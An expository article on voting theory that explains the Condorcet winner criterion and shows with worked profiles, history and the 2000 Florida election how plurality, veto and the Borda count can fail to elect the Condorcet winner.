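# The Condorcet winner criterion, and how the Borda count, plurality and other voting rules fare against it

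## Pairwise majorities and the Condorcet winner

A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate in one-on-one majority votes. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet (1743–1794), the French mathematician who held that such a candidate has the best claim to office. A voting rule satisfies the Condorcet winner criterion if it elects the Condorcet winner, alone, in every election that has one. Ordinary majority voting trivially satisfies the criterion when there are two candidates, but several of the best-known rules, including plurality, the most widely used, fail it when there are three or more.

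The Borda count also fails the Condorcet winner criterion. Under this rule, each voter ranks the candidates, each place in a ranking is worth one point more than the place below it, and the candidate with the most points wins. Contrary to what many people believe, a Condorcet winner can lose under the Borda count, but it always has an above-average score and so never finishes last. Under plurality, which counts only first places, and veto, which counts only last places, a Condorcet winner can finish last.

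### Rankings, contests and margins

The theory assumes that each voter ranks all the candidates from best to worst, without ties. Rankings are transitive, meaning that a voter who puts X above Y and Y above Z also puts X above Z. Three candidates allow six different rankings, and four allow 24. A profile is the full list of the voters' rankings in an election. A voting rule takes a profile and returns a winner, or several winners if there is a tie. If the rule treats all voters alike, the profile need only give the number of voters with each ranking.

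A pairwise contest compares two candidates by counting how many voters rank each above the other. Nobody has to hold these contests as separate ballots, since the rankings already contain the answers. The margin of X against Y is the number of voters who rank X above Y minus the number who rank Y above X. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, uses the name "net preference" for the same quantity and points out a convenient shortcut. If n is the number of voters, then

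margin of X against Y = 2 × (voters who rank X above Y) − n.

The margin of Y against X is the negative of the margin of X against Y. If n is odd, the margin is also odd, so it cannot be zero and no pairwise contest can end in a tie.

A Condorcet winner has a positive margin against every other candidate, and a Condorcet loser has a negative margin against every other candidate. A profile has at most one Condorcet winner, because two of them would each have to beat the other. Some authors also define a weak Condorcet winner, who may tie some contests but loses none, and a profile can have several of these. The definitions assume that ballots show voters' true preferences. Grofman, in *Some notes on voting schemes and the will of the majority*, includes this assumption in the definition, which covers only committee members who do not deviate from their true preferences. If voters misreport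 their rankings, the ballots may produce a different Condorcet winner than their true preferences would, or none.

### An example with four candidates

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* opens with an election in which 21 voters choose among candidates A, B, C and D.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A > B > C > D |
| 5 | A > C > B > D |
| 7 | B > D > C > A |
| 6 | C > B > D > A |

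In the contest between B and C, the groups of 5 and 6 voters rank C above B, giving C 11 votes, and the groups of 3 and 7 rank B above C, giving B 10. The table below shows the counts for all six pairs. Each entry is the number of voters who rank the row candidate above the column candidate.

| | over A | over B | over C | over D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **B** | 13 | – | 10 | 21 |
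| **C** | 13 | 11 | – | 14 |
| **D** | 13 | 0 | 7 | – |

C beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7, so C is the Condorcet winner. A loses all three of its contests by 8 to 13 and is the Condorcet loser.

A, the Condorcet loser, has the most first places, with 8. B has 7, C, the Condorcet winner, has 6, and D has none. The 13 voters who do not rank A first all rank A last, but a count of first places leaves this out.

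C is also only narrowly the Condorcet winner. If one voter from the group of five swapped B and C, B would beat C by 11 to 10 and become the Condorcet winner instead, since B already beats A and D. All 21 voters prefer B to D, but under the definition of a Condorcet winner, a unanimous victory counts no more than a one-vote victory.

### When there is no Condorcet winner

In the example, the pairwise majorities put the candidates in the order C, B, D, A, with each candidate beating everyone lower in the order. Pairwise majorities do not always produce such an order, even with only three voters and three candidates.

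| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A > B > C |
| 2 | B > C > A |
| 3 | C > A > B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. So A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. This is a majority cycle, and the profile has no Condorcet winner because every candidate loses a contest. Each voter's ranking is transitive, but the majority preference need not be, because a different pair of voters makes up each majority.

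Majority cycles can also occur in larger electorates and without such exact symmetry. Barnett's *The French Connection* translates Condorcet's first example, which has 60 voters. A has 23 first places, B has 19 and C has 18. A beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25. As Grossi notes, McGarvey proved in 1953 that every pattern of pairwise wins and losses among a set of candidates arises from some profile.

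However, a cycle rules out a Condorcet winner only if it leaves every candidate with a defeat. Suppose a fourth candidate, D, enters the three-voter election and all three voters rank D first. A, B and C still form a cycle, but D beats each of them by three votes to none, so D is the Condorcet winner.

A Condorcet winner always exists if the number of voters is odd and they all have single-peaked preferences over the same line. Preferences are single-peaked when the candidates stand in a fixed order on a line, such as from left to right in politics, and each voter has a favourite point on it and likes candidates on either side less the further they lie from that point. The Condorcet winner is then the median voter's favourite.

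Arrange the voters by the position of their favourite candidates, and let M be the middle voter's favourite. Consider any candidate L to the left of M. Every voter whose favourite is M or lies to its right prefers M to L, because M is either their favourite or lies between their favourite and L. These voters are more than half of the electorate, so M beats L. The same argument with left and right swapped shows that M beats any candidate to its right. With an even number of voters, the two middle voters may have different favourites, and the contest between those favourites can end in a tie.

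Grossi recounts a debate in the Roman Senate that comes close to this pattern. A consul had died, perhaps by suicide or perhaps killed by his freedmen, and the senators proposed three ways of dealing with the freedmen: acquittal, banishment and death. Banishment is the middle option in severity, so a senator who wanted acquittal or death was unlikely to prefer the opposite extreme to banishment. Banishment had a strong majority over each of the alternatives.

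Single-peakedness is sufficient but not necessary for a Condorcet winner, as the four-candidate example shows. If preferences are single-peaked along a line, only a candidate at one of its ends can be a voter's last choice. Some voters in the example rank A last and others rank D last, so A and D would have to be the two ends. A voter whose favourite is A would then have to rank the others in their order along the line, but the eight voters who rank A first disagree about B and C. The profile is therefore not single-peaked, yet C is the Condorcet winner. The three-voter cycle is not single-peaked either, because each of its three candidates is some voter's last choice and a line has only two ends.

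### The criterion and its neighbours

A voting rule satisfies the Condorcet winner criterion if, for every profile that has a Condorcet winner, the rule elects that candidate and nobody else. A rule that returns the Condorcet winner in a tie with other candidates therefore violates the criterion. Because the requirement covers every profile, one counterexample shows that a rule fails, even if the rule elects the Condorcet winner in almost every real election.

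The criterion requires nothing for profiles without a Condorcet winner. Grossi, for example, defines a "Condorcet rule" that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise declares a tie among all the candidates. This rule satisfies the criterion, but it would be of little help to voters whose majority preferences form a cycle. Any usable rule of this kind needs a further provision for cycles, and there are many proposals.

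The Condorcet winner criterion is easily confused with the majority criterion, which requires a rule to elect any candidate whom more than half of the voters rank first. Colorado State University's teaching sheet *Majority and Condorcet Criteria* compares the two. A candidate with more than half of the first places wins every pairwise contest, so a rule that satisfies the Condorcet winner criterion also satisfies the majority criterion, but not vice versa. Plurality satisfies the majority criterion, since nobody can have more first places than a candidate with over half of them. In the four-candidate example, however, it elects A, while the Condorcet winner criterion requires the election of C. The majority criterion does not apply there, because a majority would be 11 first places and nobody has more than 8.

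The Borda count fails even the majority criterion. Suppose three voters rank A > B > C and two rank B > C > A, with two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. A has three of the five first places but only 6 points, so B wins with 7. Barnett writes in her main text that a candidate with a majority of first places must win under the Borda count, but she correctly writes in a later note that the Borda count violates the majority criterion.

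The Condorcet loser criterion requires that a rule never elect a Condorcet loser. It neither implies the Condorcet winner criterion nor follows from it. The three-voter cycle shows that it does not follow, if a candidate D is added, this time at the bottom of every ranking. D loses each contest by three votes to none and is the Condorcet loser, but there is no Condorcet winner, so Grossi's Condorcet rule declares a four-way tie that includes D. The Borda count shows that the loser criterion does not imply the winner criterion. It never elects a Condorcet loser, whose score is always below average, but it can fail to elect a Condorcet winner. When a profile has a Condorcet winner, a rule that elects only that candidate cannot also elect the Condorcet loser.

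### Origins

Voting by pairwise comparison is much older than Condorcet. Hägele and Pukelsheim (2001), in *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems*, edit and translate three texts by Ramon Llull, a philosopher and theologian from Majorca. Probably the earliest, which they date to before 1283, describes how 16 members of a religious community choose a prelate from among themselves by comparing all 120 possible pairs. The two members being compared leave the hall, the rest vote, and the winner receives a dot. Whoever has the most dots at the end takes the office. A candidate who wins every comparison will have the most dots, so the method elects a Condorcet winner when there is one. Colomer (2013), in *Ramon Llull*, connects the proposal with a change in the medieval Church, where majority rule was replacing the older requirement of unanimity. Llull's texts were then forgotten for centuries,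 and the one about the 16 electors was rediscovered only in 1959.

The modern discussion began in the French Royal Academy of Sciences. In *On elections by ballot*, Borda argued against plurality with an example of 21 voters in which A leads with 8 first places even though 13 voters prefer B to A and 13 prefer C to A. He proposed instead to give points for each place, and showed that the totals differ only by a constant from the votes each candidate collects over all the pairwise contests. The paper appears in the Academy's volume for 1781. According to a footnote, it was first presented in 1770, but no archival evidence of this has been found. Barnett, following the historian Éric Brian, reports that Borda read it on 21 July 1784, a week after Condorcet had announced a book on the same subject. In that book, the *Essai* of 1785, Condorcet also worked from pairwise contests, but he used only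 the result of each contest and not the vote totals. The two approaches agree in Borda's example, since C has the most points and also beats both rivals, though Borda did not comment on this. Condorcet saw that they can disagree, and printed a profile of 81 voters in which Borda's method does not elect the candidate who wins every contest.

Both works were then neglected. The name "Condorcet criterion" dates only from 1958, when the Scottish economist Duncan Black published the first edition of *The Theory of Committees and Elections*, which recovered much of this history. In the preface, Black (1987) admits that when he first tried to publish on the subject he "did not even know that it had a history".

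### Positional rules

Borda defended his equal steps between places with the argument that a ranking gives no reason to suppose a larger gap between first and second than between second and third. Other steps are possible, and they lead to a whole family of rules. A positional rule fixes a list of points s₁, s₂, …, sₘ, one for each place in a ranking of m candidates, in which a lower place never earns more than a higher one. Each candidate's score is

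s₁ × (voters who rank the candidate first) + s₂ × (voters who rank the candidate second) + … + sₘ × (voters who rank the candidate last),

and the candidate with the highest score wins. Three lists matter most for the Condorcet winner criterion.

| Rule | Points with m candidates | Points with four candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1, 0, …, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Veto | 1, …, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
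| Borda count | m − 1, m − 2, …, 1, 0 | 3, 2, 1, 0 |

Veto is also called anti-plurality, because its winner is the candidate whom the fewest voters rank last. The rules that give one point to each of the top two places, or the top three, and so on, lie between plurality and veto.

Adding the same number to every entry of a list of points, or multiplying every entry by the same positive number, does not change the result. Borda gave 3, 2 and 1 points where the modern convention gives 2, 1 and 0, and the winner is the same. Changing the relative size of the steps can change the result. Grossi mentions that from 1961 to 1990 the Formula One championship, in which each race counts as a voter, gave 9, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to the first six drivers, and that the Eurovision Song Contest gives 12 and 10 points to the top two songs and then 8, 7, 6 and so on down to 1. Both are positional rules,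 but neither is a Borda count, because their steps are unequal.

In the four-candidate example, B has 7 first places, 9 second places and 5 third places, for a Borda score of 3 × 7 + 2 × 9 + 1 × 5 = 44. C has 6 first places, 5 second places and 10 third places, for a score of 18 + 10 + 10 = 38. A has 24 points and D has 20. C's score is well above the average of 31.5, but the Borda count elects B.

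## Why plurality and veto can miss the Condorcet winner

The Borda count misses C in the four-candidate example even though it uses every place in every ranking. Plurality and veto use only one place in each ranking, but the margins that determine the Condorcet winner depend on the whole ranking.

A ranking of m candidates contains m(m − 1)/2 comparisons between pairs. A voter's first choice determines only the m − 1 comparisons that involve that candidate, which is two out of three with three candidates and nine out of 45 with ten. A voter's last choice determines the same number. Borda objected to ballots with a single name because a voter who names B puts B above every rival but doesn't indicate how the rivals compare with each other.

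### Borda's example

Borda demonstrated his method on the following 21 ballots.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A > B > C |
| 7 | A > C > B |
| 7 | B > C > A |
| 6 | C > B > A |

Plurality elects A, with 8 first places against 7 for B and 6 for C. In the pairwise contests, C beats both A and B, and B beats A, each by 13 to 8. The majority order is therefore C, B, A, the reverse of the plurality order. The Borda count gives C 26 points, B 21 and A 16, so it places the Condorcet winner first, unlike in the four-candidate example.

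*Another perspective on Borda's paradox* (Diss and Tlidi, 2016) defines two paradoxes named after Borda's example. The strong Borda paradox occurs when a rule elects the Condorcet loser. The strict Borda paradox occurs when a rule reverses the whole majority order, so that the Condorcet loser wins and the Condorcet winner finishes last. Borda's profile shows both under plurality. The four-candidate example shows only the strong paradox, because plurality elects A, the Condorcet loser, but puts C third, ahead of D.

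Other sources fill in the example differently. At the start of his paper, Borda does not say how A's eight supporters rank B and C. In the Academy's printed summary, all eight prefer C to B. In *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (Doi and Nakamura 2026), all eight prefer B to C, which gives the profile 8 A>B>C, 7 B>C>A, 6 C>B>A. With this profile, B beats C by 15 to 6 and is the Condorcet winner, and the Borda scores are 28 for B, 19 for C and 16 for A.

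Plurality's flaw is that these differences do not affect its result. Let k be the number of A's supporters who rank B above C. In a contest between B and C, B gets 7 + k votes and C gets 14 − k, so C is the Condorcet winner if k is 3 or less, and B is if k is 4 or more. A, B and C have 8, 7 and 6 first-place votes whatever k is, so plurality always elects A, who loses to both B and C. The Borda scores of B and C are 20 + k and 27 − k, so the Borda count always elects the Condorcet winner in these profiles.

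Barnett also translates another profile from Condorcet's *Essai*. It has the same first-place totals as the 60-voter cycle (23 for A, 19 for B and 18 for C), but all of A's and B's supporters put C second, and C's supporters prefer B to A by 16 to 2. C now beats A by 37 to 23 and B by 41 to 19, so C is the Condorcet winner despite coming last under plurality. The cycle has no Condorcet winner, but a rule that counts only first places has to return the same result for both profiles.

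### Vote splitting

Borda compared B and C to two athletes who exhaust themselves against each other and then lose to a weaker third. B and C have 13 first places between them, but neither has as many as A. The usual name for this today is vote splitting.

Vote splitting can defeat a large majority. Suppose that a share q of the voters rank the same k candidates above everyone else and divide their first places equally, so that each of the k candidates receives a share q/k. The remaining 1 − q may all support one outsider, who then wins if 1 − q is greater than q/k, or equivalently if q is less than k/(k + 1). Kondratev and Nesterov (2018), in *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules*, prove that k/(k + 1) is the exact threshold. A majority that favours two candidates must therefore exceed two thirds of the electorate to be sure that one of them wins under plurality, and a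 majority that favours three must exceed three quarters. In Borda's example, the 13 voters who prefer both B and C to A are only 62% of the electorate, which is below the two-thirds threshold. Kondratev and Nesterov note that a party with the support of a bare majority can safely run only one candidate under plurality, so it needs a primary.

Plurality can miss the Condorcet winner even when the candidate it elects is not a Condorcet loser. In the next profile, most voters find the plurality winner acceptable but prefer another candidate.

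| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30 | A > B > C |
| 30 | C > A > B |
| 40 | B > A > C |

B wins under plurality with 40 first places, but A is the Condorcet winner, beating B by 60 to 40 and C by 70 to 30. Sixty voters prefer A to B, but half of them rank C first. Plurality gives A nothing for its 70 second places, 30 from C's supporters and 40 from B's. Nobody ranks A last. If C withdrew and nobody changed their mind about A and B, A would win by 60 to 40.

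Felsenthal (2010), in *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures*, gives an example with seven voters: three rank the candidates A>B>C, two B>C>A, and two C>B>A. Plurality elects A, although four of the seven voters rank A last and B beats both rivals head-to-head. If C withdraws, B wins. Felsenthal sees reason to disqualify any rule that can elect a candidate whom a majority ranks last, however rarely this happens.

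None of these examples has a candidate with more than half of the first places, because plurality satisfies the majority criterion.

### Majority favourites under veto

Veto lacks even this safeguard, because a candidate scores the same whether a voter ranks them first or second to last.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | X > Y > Z |
| 2 | X > Z > Y |
| 2 | Y > Z > X |
| 2 | Z > Y > X |

Five of the nine voters rank X first, so X beats both rivals by 5 to 4. But four voters rank X last, while three rank Z last and two rank Y last. Veto gives a candidate one point for each voter who doesn't rank it last, so Y wins with 7 points, ahead of Z with 6 and X with 5. Veto therefore fails the majority criterion as well as the Condorcet winner criterion.

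This failure also comes from vote splitting, but of last places instead of first places. X's four opponents all rank X last, while X's five supporters divide their last places between Y and Z. More generally, suppose there are m candidates, a share q of the voters rank X first, and everyone else ranks X last. If X's supporters spread their last places equally over the m − 1 rivals, X finishes last whenever 1 − q > q/(m − 1), which simplifies to q < (m − 1)/m. The first choice of almost two thirds of the voters can therefore finish last with three candidates, as can the first choice of almost three quarters with four.

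Under veto, a candidate can lose because a single voter ranks them last. If 99 voters rank X > Y > Z and one ranks Y > Z > X, then X has one last place and Y has none, so Y wins. Kondratev and Nesterov prove that with three or more candidates, no share of first places below 100% guarantees a win under veto.

Veto can also elect a candidate whom nobody ranks first. This happens when two voters rank Y > X > Z, two rank Z > X > Y and one ranks Y > Z > X, a small case of a construction by Doi and Nakamura. X has one last place and the others have two each, so veto elects X. But X loses to both Y and Z by 3 to 2 and is therefore the Condorcet loser. Y also beats Z by 3 to 2 and is the Condorcet winner.

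Plurality elects Y in this profile. In Borda's example, it is plurality that elects the Condorcet loser, while veto elects C, the Condorcet winner, whom only one voter ranks last. So neither rule avoids the Condorcet loser in every profile where the other does. Doi and Nakamura prove the same of any two positional rules other than the Borda count.

Veto never elects a candidate whom a majority ranks last, whereas plurality does in the four-candidate example. The veto winner has the fewest last places, so it cannot have more than the average of n/m, where n is the number of voters and m the number of candidates. In a three-candidate contest, any group of more than a third of the voters can therefore block a candidate by ranking that candidate last. Sanver (2002) proved, in *Scoring rules cannot respect majority in choice and elimination simultaneously*, that no positional rule can both reject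 every candidate whom a majority ranks last and, like plurality, always elect a candidate whom a majority ranks first.

### Counting the top two places

Under veto, B and C tie for first place in the four-candidate example with 21 points each, because no voter ranks either of them last. A has 13 last places and D has 8. C narrowly beats B head to head, but veto counts only last places, so it cannot separate them. The Condorcet winner criterion does not allow such a tie, so veto fails here too.

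A natural remedy is a rule between plurality and veto that gives one point to each of a voter's top two candidates. In the four-candidate example, B wins with 16 points, followed by C with 11, A with 8 and D with 7. The following profile, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a stranger result.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | A > D > B > C |
| 2 | B > D > A > C |
| 1 | C > A > B > D |

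A beats B and D by 3 to 2 and C by 4 to 1, so A is the Condorcet winner. But if each voter gives one point to each of their top two candidates, D gets 4 points, A gets 3, B gets 2 and C gets 1. D wins despite having no first places and losing head-to-head to both A and B. Plurality and veto do slightly better because they produce a tie between A and B, but none of the three rules elects A alone.

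A beats D by 3 votes to 2, but D finishes one point ahead of A when each voter gives a point to their top two candidates. Two voters rank D second and A third, so they give D a point and A none. The voter who ranks C first has A second and D last, and so gives A a point and D none. The other two voters rank A first and D second, so they give both a point, and their preference for A doesn't affect the result. Giving points to the top two of four candidates preserves four of the six pairwise comparisons in each ranking, one more than plurality or veto, but the comparisons it loses can still decide who is the Condorcet winner.

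### Florida in 2000

Plurality may have missed the Condorcet winner in Florida in the 2000 US presidential election. The Republican George W. Bush beat the Democrat Al Gore there by 537 votes, which won him the presidency. Ralph Nader of the Green Party received 97,488 votes. If Nader's voters had all chosen between Bush and Gore instead, and nobody else had changed their vote, Gore would have needed only 50.3% of them to win. If Gore would have beaten Bush one-on-one, he was almost certainly the Condorcet winner, since no minor candidate had nearly as much support as either of them.

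The ballots did not record second choices, so the pairwise preferences have to come from other evidence. Surveys help only a little. The national exit poll covered 13,225 voters, but only 264 of Nader's supporters gave a usable answer about their second choice, so the confidence interval for the share of them who preferred Gore to Bush runs from 59.1% to 77.9%.

Herron and Lewis (2006), in *Did Ralph Nader Spoil a Gore Presidency?*, used electronic records of nearly three million ballots from ten Florida counties, including about 48,000 votes for Nader. The records showed how each voter had voted in the other contests on the same ballot, and from these choices they estimated where voters stood on a scale from Democratic to Republican. They then assumed that Nader's voters at each point on the scale would have divided between Gore and Bush in the same proportions as other voters at that point.

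On this estimate, about 60% of Nader's voters preferred Gore and 40% preferred Bush. Two simpler methods, which matched Nader's voters with people who had voted the same way in other races, put Gore's share at 61% and 57.5%. The published version of the study, *Did Ralph Nader Spoil Al Gore's Presidential Bid?* (2007), reports the same 60–40 split. Nader's voters were less Democratic than many people assumed. In three statewide races, 18% voted for all three Democrats and 15% for all three Republicans.

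Even this modest preference would have gained Gore about 10,900 votes on Bush in the ten counties alone, some twenty times Bush's margin in the whole state. Herron and Lewis treat 60% as an upper bound because their counties leaned Democratic, but about 60% of Nader's voters in the rest of Florida would have had to prefer Bush for him to stay ahead. A third of Nader's supporters in the exit poll said they would have stayed at home without him. Herron and Lewis doubt this, since these voters took part in the other contests about as often as everyone else, and even losing a third of them would not have come close to erasing Gore's advantage.

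A fair comparison must also reassign the votes of the other minor candidates. FairVote notes in *Plurality Rules Transform the 2000 Presidential Race* that Pat Buchanan of the Reform Party and the Libertarian Harry Browne probably drew more votes from Bush than from Gore. Herron and Lewis estimate that 58% of Buchanan's voters outside Palm Beach County preferred Bush, but in the nine other counties that was worth only about 800 votes to Bush. In Palm Beach, the confusing "butterfly" ballot led some Gore supporters to vote for Buchanan by mistake, and the study estimates that Gore lost at least 2,176 votes this way. Even if all 6,791 Libertarian voters in the ten counties had preferred Bush, Gore would have gained more votes from Nader's supporters.

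Gore was therefore probably the Condorcet winner among Florida's voters, although this is inferred from their other votes. If so, plurality failed the criterion by electing Bush, who was second in the majority order. It was not a strong Borda paradox, since Bush would easily have beaten Nader head-to-head.

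## What the Borda count guarantees a Condorcet winner

Unlike plurality and veto, the Borda count uses every pairwise comparison in a ranking. A candidate earns one point from a voter for each rival that the voter ranks lower, so a voter who ranks X second among four candidates gives X two points. Each point is equivalent to a vote for X in a pairwise contest, and X's Borda score is the total of its votes against all its rivals.

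### From pairwise votes to Borda scores

X's points have the same total whether one adds them voter by voter or rival by rival. Adding them rival by rival gives

Borda score of X = (votes for X against Y) + (votes for X against Z) + …,

with one term for each rival. Feld and Grofman (1988), in *The Borda count in n-dimensional issue space*, define the Borda count in this way, as the total number of votes a candidate would get if placed in turn against each of the others. In the four-candidate example, C gets 13 votes against A, 11 against B and 14 against D. These add up to 38, the same score that C's places in the rankings gave.

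Each of the n voters casts one vote in each of the m(m − 1)/2 contests, so the scores of all m candidates add up to nm(m − 1)/2 and their average is n(m − 1)/2. A candidate who won exactly half the votes in every contest would have this average score. With 21 voters and four candidates, the average is 31.5.

Margins make the comparison with the average easier. The margin of X against Y is twice the votes for X minus n, so adding X's margins against all m − 1 rivals gives

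centred Borda score of X = 2 × (Borda score of X) − n(m − 1).

*Recursive Borda Aggregation* (Goto and Nakada, 2026) uses this conversion. The centred score ranks the candidates in the same order as the ordinary score, and it is positive, zero or negative depending on whether a candidate is above, at or below the average. The centred scores add up to zero because X's margin against Y cancels Y's margin against X. Each row of the table below gives one candidate's margins in the four-candidate example.

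| | against A | against B | against C | against D | Centred score | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | −5 | −5 | −5 | −15 | 24 |
| **B** | 5 | – | −1 | 21 | 25 | 44 |
| **C** | 5 | 1 | – | 7 | 13 | 38 |
| **D** | 5 | −21 | −7 | – | −23 | 20 |

A Condorcet winner has a positive margin against every rival, so its centred score is a sum of positive numbers and its Borda score is above average. Since the centred scores add up to zero, some other candidate must be below average, and the Condorcet winner cannot be last. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that a Condorcet loser is below average and never first. If a profile has both, the Condorcet winner therefore finishes ahead of the Condorcet loser, as C does ahead of A in the example.

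The Condorcet winner's score may be only slightly above average. With an odd number of voters, the argument guarantees only that the Condorcet winner beats each opponent by at least one vote, and so scores at least (m − 1)/2 points above the average, however many people vote. A weak Condorcet winner, who may tie some contests, can have an exactly average score, but shares last place only if all the candidates have the same score.

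### Above average but not first

A Condorcet winner can have an above-average Borda score and still lose. In the five-voter profile that showed the Borda count failing the majority criterion, three voters rank A > B > C and two rank B > C > A. A beats both rivals by 3 to 2 and scores 6 points, above the average of 5, but B wins with 7 points, while C has 2.

The margins explain the result. A beats B by 1 and C by 1, for a centred score of 2. B loses to A by 1 but beats C by 5, for a centred score of 4. B's large win over C more than makes up for its narrow defeat by A. For any two candidates X and Y, the difference between their centred scores is

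2 × (margin of X against Y) + the sum, over every other candidate Z, of (margin of X against Z − margin of Y against Z).

The contest between X and Y counts twice in the difference between their Borda scores because it raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount. But each third candidate also adds a term to that difference, and these terms can outweigh the one from the contest between X and Y.

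In the four-candidate example, C beats B by 1 vote, which puts C 2 ahead in centred scores. A adds nothing to this difference, since B and C both beat A by 5. D adds 7 − 21 = −14, because all 21 voters prefer B to D while only 14 prefer C to D. C therefore ends up 12 behind B in centred scores, or 6 in ordinary Borda points. D has the lowest Borda score and no first places, but if D withdrew and the other rankings stayed the same, the scores would be 24 for C, 23 for B and 16 for A, so C, the Condorcet winner, would win instead of B.

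Feld and Grofman derive a method of manipulation from this. Someone who wants X to overtake Y can add candidates against whom X does much better than Y does. These candidates need not be able to win, and they may even beat both X and Y. Feld and Grofman therefore recommend the Borda count only where there is no doubt about which alternatives belong on the list.

A Condorcet winner can also finish below second place under the Borda count. In the following profile, six of the ten voters rank X first, and X beats each rival by 6 to 4.

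| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | X > Y > Z > W |
| 3 | X > Z > Y > W |
| 2 | Y > Z > W > X |
| 2 | Z > Y > W > X |

The Borda scores are 19 for Y, 19 for Z, 18 for X and 4 for W. X is well above the average of 15 but finishes behind both Y and Z, because W's score is so low that the other three are all above average. The pattern works with any number of candidates, m. In the general version, X's supporters all put W last, everyone else puts X last and W just above X, and the remaining candidates share the other places evenly. X then finishes next to last whenever its share of the first places is more than 1/2 but less than 1/2 + 1/(2m). The Borda count therefore guarantees nothing more about a Condorcet winner's place than that it won't be last.

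Restricting voters to single-peaked preferences doesn't help by itself. The five-voter profile is single-peaked, with the candidates in the order A, B, C along the line, so the median voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner, but it still loses the Borda count. Feld and Grofman show that the Condorcet winner does win the Borda count if every point on the line is a possible choice and voters prefer points closer to their own position. A voter at position v prefers a point to x only if it is closer to v, and these preferred points form a segment twice as long as the distance from v to x. With infinitely many alternatives, the Borda winner is the point for which these segments have the smallest total length. That point has the smallest total distance from the voters, so it is the median, which is also the Condorcet winner.

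The agreement depends on the alternatives as well as the voters. If the voters stay on the line but the alternatives fill the plane around it, the set of points that a voter prefers to x becomes a disc, whose area grows with the square of the voter's distance from x. The Borda winner is therefore the mean of the voters' positions, while the median remains the Condorcet winner. A few voters far out at one end of the line can move the mean far from the median.

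### How large a majority is enough

A Condorcet winner can lose under the Borda count when its majorities are narrow, but not when they are all large enough. *The Borda rule, Condorcet consistency and Condorcet stability* (Baharad and Nitzan, 2003) proves that, with m candidates, a candidate has a top Borda score if at least (m − 1)/m of the voters prefer it to each rival. The threshold is two thirds of the voters with three candidates, three quarters with four and nine tenths with ten.

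The proof compares X with one rival at a time. Suppose that a share p of the n voters prefer X to Y. Each of them gives X at least one point more than Y. Each of the others gives Y at most m − 1 points more than X, which happens when the voter ranks Y first and X last. Therefore

X's score − Y's score ≥ pn − (1 − p)n(m − 1) = n(pm − (m − 1)).

The right-hand side is zero or more when p is at least (m − 1)/m. If this holds for every rival, no candidate can score higher than X. The majorities against different rivals need not be made up of the same voters.

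With majorities of exactly (m − 1)/m, X may tie for first place. If two voters rank A > B > C and one ranks B > C > A, A beats each rival by two thirds to one third, but A and B tie with 4 points each. The Condorcet winner criterion requires X to win alone, so the guarantee requires majorities larger than (m − 1)/m.

This threshold cannot be lowered. Suppose that a share p of the voters rank A first and B second, while the rest rank B first and A last. Each voter in the first group gives A one point more than B, and each voter in the second gives B m − 1 points more than A, so B outscores A whenever p is below (m − 1)/m. With ten candidates and 100 voters, A can be the first choice of 89 voters and still lose, with 89 × 9 = 801 points to B's 89 × 8 + 11 × 9 = 811.

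This is a worst case, and many Condorcet winners with smaller majorities still win the Borda count, including C in Borda's own example, who gets 13 of the 21 votes in each contest. The worst case also assumes that A's supporters vote sincerely. If they coordinate, they can keep A first and spread the lower places evenly among A's rivals, so that no rival collects most of the second places. Baharad and Nitzan note that a coalition then needs only (2m − 2)/(3m − 2) of the voters to ensure its favourite wins, or 4/7 (about 57%) with three candidates.

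In the five-voter profile, three voters (60%) support A. Brams and Fishburn point out in *Voting Procedures* that these three could elect A by insincerely reporting A > C > B. A would still have 6 points, but B would fall to 4 and C would rise only to 5.

Majority cycles are also impossible when more than (m − 1)/m of the voters support each victory. Suppose X₁ beats X₂, X₂ beats X₃ and so on back to X₁, each by such a majority. By the inequality above, each candidate would have a higher Borda score than the next, so X₁ would have a higher score than itself. Diss and Gori (2020), in *Majority properties of positional social preference correspondences*, note that the Borda count offers this alternative proof of a known result. Majorities of exactly (m − 1)/m can still form a cycle, as in the three-voter cycle, where two of the three voters support each victory and all three candidates have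 the same Borda score.

The size of the majority that guarantees a candidate's election doesn't by itself distinguish the Borda count from plurality. *The q-Condorcet efficiency of positional rules* (Courtin, Martin and Moyouwou, 2013) finds that with three candidates, both rules always elect a candidate whom more than two thirds of voters prefer to each rival, while veto has no such threshold. For plurality with m candidates and n voters, suppose more than (m − 1)/m of the voters prefer X to each rival. Then each rival is the first choice of fewer than n/m voters, so X is the first choice of more than n/m and wins.

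The difference appears when the full ranking of the candidates matters. Suppose that 99 voters rank X > Y > Z and one ranks Z > X > Y. Plurality rightly elects X, but it ranks Z above Y because Z has one first-place vote and Y has none, even though 99 of the 100 voters prefer Y to Z. The Borda count ranks Y above Z, by 99 points to 2.

For any positional rule, let G be the difference between the points for first and last place, and let g be the smallest step between two neighbouring places. Diss and Gori prove that X always finishes above Y if more than G/(G + g) of voters prefer X to Y, and that no lower threshold guarantees this. With three or more candidates, plurality and veto give some neighbouring places the same points, so g is zero and even a unanimous preference is not enough. With m candidates, the m − 1 steps add up to G, so g is at most G/(m − 1), and it equals this only when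 all the steps are equal. The Borda count therefore has the lowest threshold of all positional rules, (m − 1)/m. With seven drivers, the old Formula One points of 9, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 would have a threshold of nine tenths, while the Borda count's is six sevenths.

### The only positional rule with this guarantee

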